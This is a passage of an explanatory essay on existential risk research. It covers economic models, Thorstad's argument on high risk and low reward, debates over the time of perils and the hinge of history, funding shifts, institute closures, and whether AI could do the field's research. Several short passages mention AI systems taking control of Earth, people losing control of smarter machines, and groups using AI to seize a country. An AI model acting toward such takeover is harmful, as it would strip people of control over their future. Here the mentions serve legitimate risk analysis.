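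Governments face a similar problem with one another. Growiec and Prettner compare the AI race to a game in which every player would be better off if all held back, but none can trust the others to do so. Countries may also want different things. Suppose AI offers 10% growth at a 2% yearly risk, and $\gamma$ is 2. Americans should refuse, because they value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption, which is above the limit of five. In a country with half their consumption, the figure is two and a half, and people there should run the system until they are about 70% richer. Each choice would be sensible for the country making it, but an extinction would kill the people of both.

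Spending may also be low because advocates have made the wrong case to voters. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that an appeal to all future generations would justify too much, including extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They say democratic governments can't base policy on it, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more. Jones's calculations also support spending much more, and most of them don't count future people.

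But governments have had the ordinary argument for years, and agencies routinely use the $10 million figure to assess road safety and pollution. Applying it to extinction also requires officials to accept a probability that experts dispute and to spend money on a disaster that no voter has seen. During the pandemic, by contrast, people could see hospitals filling up, and many stayed home without being told to.

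## Does a higher risk make work against it more valuable?

A higher risk makes work against it more valuable if the danger is temporary, but it can make the work less valuable if the danger lasts. A high risk means there is more to prevent, but if it stays high, humanity will probably die out within a few centuries even if it survives this one, so saving it now gains less. Much of the field bases its case on the distant future, and the philosopher David Thorstad argues that high estimates of risk weaken that case.

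### Why the level of risk can cancel out

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad examines two claims that people often make together: that existential risk is very high (he uses 20% a century), and that reducing it is astronomically valuable, far more than fighting poverty or disease. People usually take the first claim to support the second.

He starts with a simple model that, according to Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, comes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, $v$. Each century also carries the same risk of extinction, $r$. Let $F$ be the expected value of the future. With probability $1-r$ humanity survives this century, gains $v$, and then faces the same future again, so

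$$F = (1-r)(v + F) \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad F = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Surviving this century is worth $v + F$, which equals $v/r$. Now suppose somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction $f$ and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of survival rises by $fr$, so the gain is

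$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

The value of reducing the risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. For example, reducing a 20% risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survival is worth $5v$, so the gain is $0.1v$. Reducing a 2% risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by only 0.2 points, but survival is worth $50v$, so the gain is again $0.1v$.

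Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only $v$. That is a lot, since $v$ covers the lives of billions of people, but it limits how valuable a small project can be. If ten billion people live in a century, removing a trillionth of the risk would be worth a hundredth of one life. Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

### When high risk makes the work less valuable

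Halving a large risk may be harder than halving a small one, so Thorstad also considers removing a fixed number of percentage points. Removing 0.1 points is worth $0.005v$ if the risk is 20% and $0.5v$ if it is 0.2%, a hundred times as much. The right comparison depends on what the same effort can achieve at each level of risk. In the simple model, a higher risk makes the work more valuable only if the same effort removes a larger fraction of it. That could happen if a large risk has some easy and obvious remedies.

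Future centuries might also be better than this one, with more people living longer and happier lives. Such growth makes survival more valuable at any level of risk, but the increase is greatest when the risk is low, because humanity then has a better chance of reaching the best centuries. The table shows the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth. Counting this century as the first, the tenth is worth 10 times as much as this one with linear growth, 100 times with quadratic growth and 1,000 times with cubic growth.

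| Growth in value | Risk of 20% a century | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.1v$ | $0.1v$ | $0.1v$ |
| Linear | $0.5v$ | $5v$ | $50v$ |
| Quadratic | $4.5v$ | $495v$ | $49{,}950v$ |
| Cubic | $60.5v$ | $73{,}505v$ | 75 million $v$ |

Cubic growth could occur if people settled space in every direction at once, because the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. Thorstad doubts that they would expand so steadily and notes that a late start would greatly reduce these values.

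*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that advanced technology might create an enormous amount of well-being in a short time, even if humanity is doomed in the long run. Suppose that this century and the next four are worth $v$ each, and every later century is worth $1{,}000v$. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about $33v$ if the risk is always 20% a century, and about $90v$ if it is always 2%. High risk still makes the work less valuable, but the work is worth hundreds of times more than in the simple model. The reply is therefore a stronger objection to Thorstad's claim that the value is modest than to his claim that high risk lowers it.

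The work might reduce the risk in every future century, not just this one. If the risk starts at 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth five ninths of $v$, and even cutting it by nine tenths is worth only $45v$. Thorstad considers the assumption of a permanent cut generous, because few policies have effects that last for thousands of years.

The same reasoning applies to work on a single danger when others remain. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) re-examines Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's calculation for a $250 billion programme that reduces the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assume that humanity would otherwise last a million years, and with one of their methods for estimating the risk, the programme costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% a century from all causes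 and counts only the programme's effect on this century. The cost per year of life then rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best health charities. With a total risk of 1% a century, it would be $1,800 to $5,000.

Thorstad makes a related criticism of Bostrom, who calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. That figure assumes that humanity would otherwise live on Earth for another billion years. If the risk were constant, it would have to be below about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long.

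There may also be fewer future people than the field expects. MacAskill has imagined 50 quadrillion people still to be born on Earth. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that, even without a catastrophe, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman. The number of lives lost to extinction would then be only a few times the number at stake today. But von Foerster's forecast of infinite population shows how wrong people can be when they extend a trend in births too far, and a projection of permanent decline could fail too.

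### If the danger is temporary

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, gave the field its best-known reason to worry about extinction in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone, and judged the second many times worse because nobody would be left to have descendants. In the same book he called the next few centuries the most important in human history. In 1994 Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils" that civilisations on many planets might enter when they invent technology powerful enough to destroy them. Some would limit its use and survive, while others would perish. In 2011 Parfit wrote that "We live during the hinge of history", and that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries.

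Parfit hardly argued for this view. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), MacAskill reports only one argument, from a 2015 talk in which Parfit said the present would be the most dangerous period because people had not yet spread to other planets. Ord developed the idea at much greater length in *The Precipice*.

If the hypothesis is true, reducing this century's risk can be worth far more than Thorstad's result implies. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth $1{,}000v$ instead of $5v$. Reducing the risk by a tenth still adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, but the gain is now $20v$, 200 times as much as in the simple model.

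For a perilous period of $N$ centuries, followed by a risk of $r_l$ a century, *High risk, low reward* gives the value of reducing this century's risk by a fraction $f$ as

$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + f\,r\,(1-r)^{N-1}\,\frac{v(1-r_l)}{r_l}$$

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the perilous centuries, which is never more than $fv$. The rest is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety. For a cut of a tenth, starting from 20%, the values are:

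| Later risk per century | 1 perilous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2v$ | $1.6v$ | $0.9v$ | $0.4v$ | $0.1v$ | $0.1v$ |
| 0.1% | $20v$ | $16v$ | $8.3v$ | $2.8v$ | $0.4v$ | $0.1v$ |
| 0.01% | $200v$ | $160v$ | $82v$ | $26.9v$ | $3v$ | $0.1v$ |

Work against existential risk is extremely valuable only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only for a weekend, she should do a lot to survive it, because she will probably live a long time afterward. If it lasts all year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does today, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

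By the formula, a given percentage cut in this century's risk improves the chance of reaching safety most when $r$ is about $1/N$. If only this century is perilous, a higher risk always makes the cut more valuable. If the danger lasts ten centuries, the value peaks at a risk of about 10% a century. In that case, with a later risk of 0.1% a century, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth $0.9v$ if the risk is 1%, $3.9v$ if it is 10%, and $0.5v$ if it is 40%. People who think the danger is very high therefore have a stronger case for work against it only if they also expect the danger to end soon.

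### Will the danger end?

Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wise enough to manage its power. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who has yet to learn patience, prudence and other virtues. Thorstad objects that neither explains why wisdom should grow so fast or how it would reduce the risk so much. For example, uniting the world would make governments care about everyone, not just their own citizens. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so unity would give their governments at most 20 times as many people to protect. Voters might also reject a government much more patient than they are.

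Humanity would also have to stay wise. Thorstad calculates that if humanity aims for an average risk of one in a million per generation, it would take 100,000 risk-free generations to offset one with a risk of one in ten. Each generation would have to make sacrifices mainly for later ones, without being able to force them to do the same.

Another hope is that richer societies will spend enough on safety. Thorstad thinks Aschenbrenner's early economic model is among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he objects that it treats consumption as the source of danger, when most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. His later version, written with Trammell, makes technology the source, which largely answers this objection. It still assumes a planner who spends sensibly on safety, and Thorstad doubts that governments will. He adds that safety technology can itself be dangerous,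 since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but natural risks make up only a tiny part of the total in Ord's estimates. A ship could carry a virus to Mars, and an AI system that had taken control of the Earth could probably overpower a small colony. Ćirković replies that people in distant star systems would have years of warning, because nothing travels faster than light. That distance might eventually protect humanity, but settling many stars would take millennia, and in the table above 20 perilous centuries remove most of the value of acting now.

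Many people in the field instead expect advanced AI to end the danger by defending humanity against every other threat. *High risk, low reward* sets this argument aside in a footnote. In an online discussion of Riley Harris's summary, one commenter complained that Thorstad had left out the main reason people believe in a time of perils. Another replied that it was wishful thinking to expect AI to remove almost all risk permanently, and pointed out that AI that permanently halved a 20% risk would raise the value of the future only from $4v$ to $9v$.

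A third participant asked what could cause a 10% risk every century forever, arguing that once people had invented nearly everything possible, no new weapon could surprise them and they could build defences against all the known ones. This is a good objection to the simple model, because transition risk should end when the inventions do. But state risk could continue. As another commenter argued, if machines remain much cleverer than people, there may be some chance in every century that people lose control of them.

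Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" in 2022. *High risk, low reward* calls the arguments for it inconclusive, which is easier to defend. In an online comment, Thorstad says that without a specific reason to believe the hypothesis, people should give it a probability below one in a million, because few quantities in nature rise sharply, then fall almost to zero and stay there forever.

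But a constant high risk is an odd assumption too. Natural risk is tiny, so if the total risk is now 20% a century, it must have risen enormously in a short time, and it could plausibly change again. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead on a similar point, that it would be overconfident to give survival for a billion years either a very high or a very low probability.

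The hypothesis can also matter even if it is unlikely. If it would make a piece of work worth $20v$, a one in 200 chance that it is true adds $0.1v$, as much as the same work is worth in the simple model. A one in a million chance adds almost nothing. A chance of at least a few per cent that the danger will end seems justified, mainly because dangerous inventions may run out and AI may help with defence. That is enough to make the work much more valuable than in the simple model, though nobody can say how much more without knowing how low the later risk would be.

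### Is this the most influential time?

Even if the present is dangerous, a donor might do more good by investing her money and letting someone spend it later. MacAskill therefore defines how influential a time is by how much good a given amount of money or work can be expected to do if people use it directly then. A dangerous century isn't influential in this sense if nobody can reduce the danger. He also considers that the present might be influential because people may soon build AI that lets whoever controls it fix their values in place forever.

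MacAskill gives two arguments against the claim that this is the most influential time. The first is that if humanity settles the galaxy, a trillion trillion people may still be born, so the chance that any particular person is among the million most influential would be one in a million trillion before considering other evidence. The second is that people's influence seems to have grown with their knowledge. An educated European in 1600 knew little about how to improve the distant future and held many moral views that now look badly wrong. If that trend continues, later people will be more influential than those alive today.

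Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill has changed the question. Parfit thought the present was decisive because humanity might die out, but MacAskill's calculation assumes that it survives and fills the galaxy. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, a given person has at least a one in 77,000 chance of being among the million most influential people living now or later. That is about 13 trillion times MacAskill's figure. It is still a low starting probability, but ordinary evidence could overcome it.

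The argument from growing influence has problems too. Mogensen notes that it treats people today as more influential than everyone before them, which is the kind of claim that MacAskill's other argument makes unlikely. The argument from growing influence also depends on an unclear distinction between spending and investing. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting new altruists as investment but seems to count lasting changes to a society's values as spending, although both work by influencing later people.

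*Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* points out that anyone deciding whether to spend or invest only needs to compare the present with times their money could reach. MacAskill calculates that money earning 5% a year would grow 17,000-fold in 200 years. If that return is one percentage point above the growth rate of the world economy, the money's share of the economy would grow sevenfold. Safety work would probably become more expensive as wages rose, so sevenfold is the better guide to how much more the money could buy. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later century, cutting it by a given proportion is worth 200 times as much now as later, which far exceeds the sevenfold gain from investing. If the danger lasts for many centuries, investing may well be better.

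### What acceleration changes

Faster progress could make present work more valuable by ending the dangerous period sooner. If the risk is 20% per century during that period and 0.1% per century afterwards, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth $8.3v$ when the period lasts five centuries and $16v$ when it lasts two.

The work could become more valuable even if faster progress made nobody safer. Suppose all the danger of those five centuries came from inventions, and people now made the same inventions within one century. The total chance of catastrophe would still be about 67%, but all of it would fall in this century. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about $67v$. That reduction might also be harder to achieve, because researchers would have a fifth of the time to deal with the same dangers.

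But acceleration could lead to a world that stays dangerous. If the risk after this century settled at 1% instead of 0.1%, the value of the same work would fall from $20v$ to $2v$, and if it stayed at 20% forever, to $0.1v$. Thorstad warns that people usually think the present is dangerous because technology has become very powerful, which suggests that the future will be more dangerous still. MacAskill adds that if the worst danger is yet to come, that later time may matter more than the present.

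Someone who says that faster progress makes the field's work more valuable therefore has to explain why the danger would end. A forecast that the risk will rise over the next few decades isn't enough, because the risk could then fall or stay high.

### More danger, more workers

The value of one more researcher also depends on how many others are already at work. MacAskill describes a model by Trammell in which the good that money does depends on how much people spend, how influential the time is, and how quickly returns diminish. For a field of $W$ workers facing a danger of size $D$, a simple version makes the value of one more worker proportional to

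$$\frac{D}{W^{\eta}}$$

where $\eta$ measures how quickly the best opportunities run out. This assumes that a greater danger makes the work more valuable in proportion, as it does for a given percentage cut if only this century is perilous.

If $\eta$ is 1, the value of another worker is inversely proportional to the number already there. Suppose the danger doubles and the field grows tenfold. One more worker does a fifth as much good as before, even though the field as a whole may be doing much more. If $\eta$ is 0.5, the figure is a little under two thirds. At about 0.3 the two changes cancel out, and below that the extra worker does more good than before.

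The right value of $\eta$ probably differs between problems. A second team repeating a survey of experts adds little, but a biologist and an engineer may achieve more together than either could alone. New technology can also create problems that hardly anyone has studied, even when the field as a whole is crowded. The first few people to work on such a problem could do as much good as the field's founders did, while another researcher on an old problem might add very little.

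### Counting only people now alive

The disputes about later centuries don't matter to someone who wants to protect only people now alive. For her, cutting the risk by a given percentage is more valuable when the risk is higher. If the danger came soon enough to threaten all of today's 8.3 billion people, cutting the risk by a tenth would save about 166 million of them on average if it fell from 20% to 18%, but only about 17 million if it fell from 2% to 1.8%.

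Thorstad accepts that some work might be worth its cost for this reason alone, and says his arguments do little to challenge it. Jones's calculations about AI also depend mostly on this reason, since they use what people would pay to avoid their own deaths.

This case is much easier to defend, but it doesn't support every project. A project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would save at most 830,000 people on average. Charities that give out bed nets against malaria can save a life for about $5,000, so the project would have to cost less than about $4 billion to compete with them.

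The $250 billion programme against biological catastrophe would cost far more per life saved than a bed net charity. If the risk of such a catastrophe is 2% a century, the highest of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates, removing a hundredth of it would cost about $150,000 for each person saved, well below the $10 million at which American agencies value a life. If the risk is 0.005%, the cost rises to about $60 million. These figures leave out the smaller outbreaks that the programme would also prevent, which are far more likely than extinction and could be the best reason to pay for it.

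## Is the field growing, and could it be absorbed or replaced?

The field publishes far more than it did in 2010, but two of its best-known institutes have closed and others are short of money. Meanwhile, groups that work only on AI or on biology are growing fast. Specialists could take over most of the work on particular dangers, but they are less likely to take over questions that fall outside any one speciality, such as how one danger sets off another. Advanced AI might eventually answer those questions too, though some preparations have to start before such AI exists.

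### What a count of papers shows

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, made the first systematic count of the field's literature. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, for documents containing the phrase "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. They then grouped documents that cite the same earlier works. Two papers that cite the same three studies of nuclear winter, for example, are probably part of the same discussion. A shared reference counted for less if many other documents also cited it, so that a few famous works would not link everything. After removing groups on unrelated subjects, they had 1,105 documents in ten clusters: the field's foundations, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security and resilience, risk management, reasoning about risk,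 and new biotechnologies.

The number of documents published each year rose from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, growing about 23% a year, or doubling every three years and four months. But 150 documents across ten clusters is an average of only 15 per cluster, and about a quarter of the total is on AI. Output fell in 2020, although scientific publishing as a whole did not. Only the pandemics cluster grew that year, so Jehn and colleagues think researchers dropped other subjects to work on COVID-19.

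The field can shrink quickly if one or two organisations lose their funding, because few people and places produce its work. Authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60% of the publications, and about three quarters of authors are men. Many of the most prolific authors work, or worked, at four organisations: Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe that blocks sunlight or wrecks industry. A handful of authors wrote most of the documents in the food security cluster. The field has no journal of its own, and its conferences take place almost entirely in the United States and Britain.

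A search for two phrases can both overcount and undercount relevant papers. It picks up papers that use "existential risk" for a threat to one patient or one industry, and some of these remain in the yearly totals. It also misses relevant work that uses neither phrase. For example, Jehn's search didn't find a study he co-wrote on how seaweed could feed people after a nuclear war. The search also misses much technical research on AI safety, which appears on online forums instead of in journals.

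Some of the growth might therefore reflect wider use of a phrase. Jehn and colleagues respond that a separate bibliography, in which researchers tag relevant papers by hand, shows the same upward trend. This supports the conclusion that the field is growing, but doesn't confirm the exact rate.

The timing is a bigger problem for judging how the field is doing now. A paper published in 2023 usually reports work funded a year or more earlier, so the count does not reflect the closures and funding cuts that followed.

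### Institutes that closed and institutes that grew

Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024, after 19 years. The Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, had told it to stop hiring and fundraising, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. According to Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, the faculty did not publicly explain the freeze. The institute complained of administrative obstacles, and The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* reports that a final account by Anders Sandberg, one of its longest-serving researchers, also blamed bureaucracy. In Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*, a university spokesperson said that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue the work.

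Lack of money doesn't seem to have caused the closure. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, recommended a grant of up to £13.4 million over three years, much of it conditional on the institute hiring people. The institute couldn't use the conditional money while it was barred from hiring. The closure is therefore better evidence of poor relations between one institute and its faculty than of weak demand for the research.

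A commenter on the online announcement *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* named the Global Priorities Institute as the closest thing to FHI left at Oxford. Fifteen months later, at the end of July 2025, that institute closed too. In seven years it had held 20 academic workshops and trained young economists who went on to universities such as Stanford and MIT. The institute says a community of interested researchers will continue many parts of its work.

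Its publications show what kind of work has lost institutional support. They include Thorstad's argument that high existential risk can make reducing that risk less valuable, Mogensen's reply to MacAskill, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of growth, and Shulman and Thornley's case against relying on longtermism in politics. These papers test the field's own assumptions, and a laboratory that makes AI systems safer or a team that screens DNA orders has little reason to fund such work.

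Some of the institute's former staff have found other places to work. MacAskill, for example, published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* through Forethought, a small non-profit that now concentrates on how the world should handle very advanced AI. A non-profit can hire without a faculty's approval, but it depends more directly on donors. Forethought also covers a narrower range of subjects than the institute did.

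The Cambridge centre is still open. It is now one of three research centres in the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, and the political scientist S.M. Amadae has directed it since March 2025, according to the institute's profile *Sonja Amadae*. It has started a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience, which covers AI, nuclear risks, pandemics and disaster studies, according to Cambridge Network's job advertisement *Teaching Associate (Fixed Term)*. A degree course helps a field survive because it brings in students and fees every year, whereas a research grant runs out. In May 2026 the centre also launched a free online textbook and course on nuclear weapons, as the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* reported.

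The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is much smaller. Baum's *2024 Annual Report* describes an advising programme that included conversations with 23 people and 16 introductions, and a fellowship programme with three fellows. These programmes are useful to newcomers, but they could not replace what Oxford lost.

Specialised groups, meanwhile, are expanding. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), GovAI, an AI policy research organisation that began inside the Future of Humanity Institute, called 2025 its most productive year for research. It took in its largest-ever group of year-long visitors, opened a London office and plans a larger presence in Washington. Former participants in its programmes went to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that the AI team at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tripled its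 staff in 2025. Organisations write annual reports partly to impress donors, and a team that tripled may have started very small. Still, staff can be counted, and none of the general institutes has reported similar growth.

### Who pays

A few wealthy donors have financed most of this. Besides its grant to the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy recommended £2,395,000 for the running costs of the Global Priorities Institute. It also paid for Jehn and colleagues' review. At Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, funded a five-year post for the centre's director. Its *University of Cambridge*, a page on a further $1 million grant, says the centre could not have recruited a director without that support.

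The danger of relying on so few people became obvious in November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. In just a few months earlier that year, the FTX Future Fund, which drew on his fortune, had become one of the field's largest funders. The fund collapsed with the exchange, and organisations that had counted on its grants had to find the money elsewhere or cut their plans.

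Funders have also shifted money towards AI. When the review came out, Jehn posted a summary online, *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (FJehn, 2025), and added in a comment that the paper now felt "a bit like a requiem to the field". He wrote that every researcher on non-AI risks he had talked to in the past year was quite concerned about the field's future because so much of the money was going to AI. His employer, ALLFED, had to cut a large part of its programmes and appealed for $800,000. He warned that if AI turned out less dangerous than funders feared, they might find in five years that most organisations working on other risks had disappeared.

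Jehn is not neutral, because he wants money for his own employer. But he also had some reason to keep quiet, because he was criticising Open Philanthropy, which had paid for his review. One figure supports him. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site produced largely by software, the Survival and Flourishing Fund made $34.33 million in grants in 2025, with 86% going to AI safety. That would leave less than $5 million for everything else from the fund, which is financed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The site can easily be wrong, so the number is only a rough indication.

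The shift may be a sensible response to the evidence. Even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI the largest share of a little extra money. But they were not dividing an entire budget, and a cut of a few hundred thousand dollars can end a line of research on another danger. Closing a small organisation is also hard to undo, since its staff take their experience to other jobs.

Some money still goes to other dangers. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, runs a fund for global catastrophic risks. According to its *2025 Impact Report*, it focused much of its attention that year on competition between great powers and helped set up a partnership of funders. One of its grants supported research on how to end a nuclear war once it has started, a subject Founders Pledge considers overlooked. These grants went largely to policy institutes and groups that arrange talks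 between governments, so they may reduce danger without adding to the general study of existential risk.

### What governments have done

Officials have begun to use the field's vocabulary, and in a few cases they have acted. The clearest result is the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which led to RAND's assessment two years later. Most countries have done less, but an assessment only protects people if someone uses it to change a plan or a budget.

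In 2024, governments at the United Nations agreed the Pact for the Future, which explicitly mentions existential risks and supports global governance of long-term risks. The pact shows that diplomats have accepted the idea of governing such risks, but Jehn and colleagues wrote in 2025 that much of it was still at the planning stage and that nobody had put it into practice in a meaningful way.

Most governments do not include the field's findings in their national risk assessments, which rank possible dangers. This is partly because officials usually place each danger on a grid by likelihood and harm. If the top category for harm begins at 1,000 deaths, a flood that kills 2,000 people and a pandemic that kills two million fall into the same category.

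Short time horizons also hide dangers. A disaster with a 1% chance each year has only a 2% chance within two years, but a 22% chance within 25. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, researchers in New Zealand, have recommended that governments look further ahead, consult more outside experts and make the process less secretive. Jehn and colleagues add that most agencies deal with one kind of hazard, so no official is responsible for catastrophes in general.

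The field has had smaller successes. Its researchers in Cambridge helped set up a group on future generations in the British Parliament, and brought diplomats and scientists together to discuss why the treaty on biological weapons was falling behind the science. Such meetings create contacts, but it's hard to trace later decisions to them.

Direct influence on governments now comes more from specialists. When Britain's AI Security Institute hires somebody trained at GovAI, the government gains a person who can help test a model, but not necessarily one whose job is to ask whether AI deserves more of the budget than pandemics do.

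### Does attention follow danger?

If attention rose and fell with danger, faster and riskier technology would automatically bring the field more money and influence. Nuclear weapons are a good test of whether it does, because the danger from them has changed so much since 1945.

Attention to a risk does not always follow the danger. It did after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the threat of a large nuclear war receded and several foundations that had funded work on it in the 1980s moved on to other subjects. But in 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, then the largest private funder of research and advocacy on nuclear policy, announced that it would leave the subject, and it went ahead even after Russia had invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and begun to hint at using nuclear weapons. By January 2026 the Doomsday Clock was closer to midnight than ever, but private funding for preventing nuclear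 war had not recovered to match.

MacArthur left because it no longer saw a way to reach its large goals, not because it thought the danger had passed. It judged the marginal value of its money to be low even though the danger was high. That may have been a mistake, since losing the biggest funder probably left good projects unfunded. Still, its decision shows why a rising danger may not attract donors.

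Nuclear danger depends more on the chance of war than on the number of weapons, because a few hundred warheads are enough to destroy the major cities of any country. The fall from some 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to around 12,000 today therefore does not by itself show that the danger has fallen. Funding also depends on the stock market and on who sits on a foundation's board, so the comparison can show that money does not reliably follow danger, but it cannot show what determines funding.

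Official attention differs from the field's. Boyd and Wilson searched the UN's digital library for mentions of dangers that could threaten humanity's existence and found that 69% concerned nuclear war. In Jehn and colleagues' study, nuclear war does not form its own cluster. They explain that nuclear researchers had their own community decades before anyone spoke of existential risk and did not need the new label. The same may be true of ecosystem collapse, which biologists study widely but the field has largely ignored.

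Attention can also shift quickly after a visible disaster. In 2020 researchers turned to pandemics within months. COVID-19 made people notice the danger from engineered viruses, though that danger had existed for years. AI has attracted attention in a similar way since chatbots became common, but donors close to the technology industry had already been worried about it for a decade and had money to spend.

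A forecast of higher risk is therefore a poor guide to whether the field will grow. Growth depends on whether the danger is visible, whether a few funders believe they can reduce it, and whether they think a general institute should get the money.

### Absorption by specialists

Researchers in AI safety, biosecurity and government could take over the field's subjects, while the general institutes gradually disappear. This has partly happened already. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* quotes the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, in which the institute claimed to have helped start several new fields, including AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and AI governance. Both fields now have their own organisations and funders, and both continued after the institute closed.

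Specialists often do the work better. SecureBio's team includes virologists and software engineers, and it tries to measure whether an AI model makes people better able to do harm with biology, rather than testing only the model's knowledge of biology. A philosopher who writes about extinction in general could not run such a test. A company or ministry is more likely to trust someone who knows its machines or laws.

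Absorption can make a healthy field look like it is dying. An engineer who designs a better air filter for hospitals has no reason to cite Bostrom, so her paper would not appear in a search for "existential risk". If other professions adopted all the field's ideas as ordinary practice, the yearly count of papers found by such a search might fall to zero.

Work that helps against several dangers at once can go unfunded if each funder focuses on only one. Suppose a plan to produce food without sunlight costs $10 million and is worth $5 million to each of three groups: people who worry about nuclear war, people who worry about volcanoes, and people who worry about asteroids. The plan is worth $15 million in total, yet each group would be right to refuse to pay for it alone. They could share the cost, but somebody has to notice the overlap and bring them together. ALLFED works on almost exactly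 this problem, and its troubles suggest that specialist funders don't fill such gaps on their own.

Specialists can also miss how one disaster causes another. In 2013, Seth Baum and two colleagues described an example in which governments cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or a pandemic stopped the spraying, the particles would fall out and the planet would warm rapidly, just when societies were least able to cope.

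Some invented numbers show how large the error could be. Say that in a normal year the spraying has a 0.1% chance of stopping, that war breaks out in 1% of years, and that a war stops the spraying half of the time. The yearly chance of a stop is then

$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.5 \approx 0.006$$

or about 0.6%. An engineer who studied only the equipment would report 0.1%, a sixth of the true figure, and a military analyst who studied only the war would leave out the sudden warming that followed it. Each could be excellent at her job. Of course, the two could simply talk to each other, and good climate scientists do think about politics. But neither has a duty to do so, and there are many more pairs of dangers than there are dangers. Eight dangers make 28 pairs.

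### Could AI do the research instead?

If AI can soon do most research, it might replace this field's researchers along with those in other fields. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to help considerably with big strategic questions like those they discuss, even before the period of fastest progress is over. Software could take over tasks such as reviewing thousands of papers, building a model of the world's food trade, or checking the algebra in an argument about risk.

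The prospect of AI taking over research makes some present work pointless. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of searching for new medicines by hand just before AI transforms the search. Such work helps only for the short time before AI can do it. Suppose that in four years AI will be able to do a certain study in a week. A researcher who would need five years for the study should not start it, but one who could finish it in a year would provide the answer three years early, which could be very valuable if governments have to make a decision that depends on it in the meantime.

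Some people argue that making AI safe is the only problem worth working on now, because if that fails, nothing else will matter, and if it succeeds, AI will solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can wait. For example, they expect molecular nanotechnology to arrive late in the period of rapid progress and see limited value in preparing for it today, though they would like a few people to become experts on it.

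Other problems can't be left for more powerful AI to solve, because they could do their damage before it is available. A group of people might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. They would then control the more powerful AI that came later, so it couldn't be used to undo the takeover. Someone might also use earlier AI to build and use a weapon before more powerful AI could help prevent it.

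The chance to put a solution in place can also pass before the problem arrives. International rules on autonomous weapons are taking shape now and could last for decades, just as the last major treaty on outer space has stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Negotiators have to start on new treaties and institutions years ahead, since AI advice might not speed up their work much.

Agreements about sharing power depend on timing for another reason. Before anyone knows whether the United States or China will be ahead in AI, both might promise to share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse reason that a country would prefer a guaranteed fifth of the enormous wealth AI could create to a one in five chance of all of it, because the first part of such a fortune is worth much more to its citizens than the last. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to sign, and later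 research, however good, could not recreate the uncertainty that made the deal attractive.

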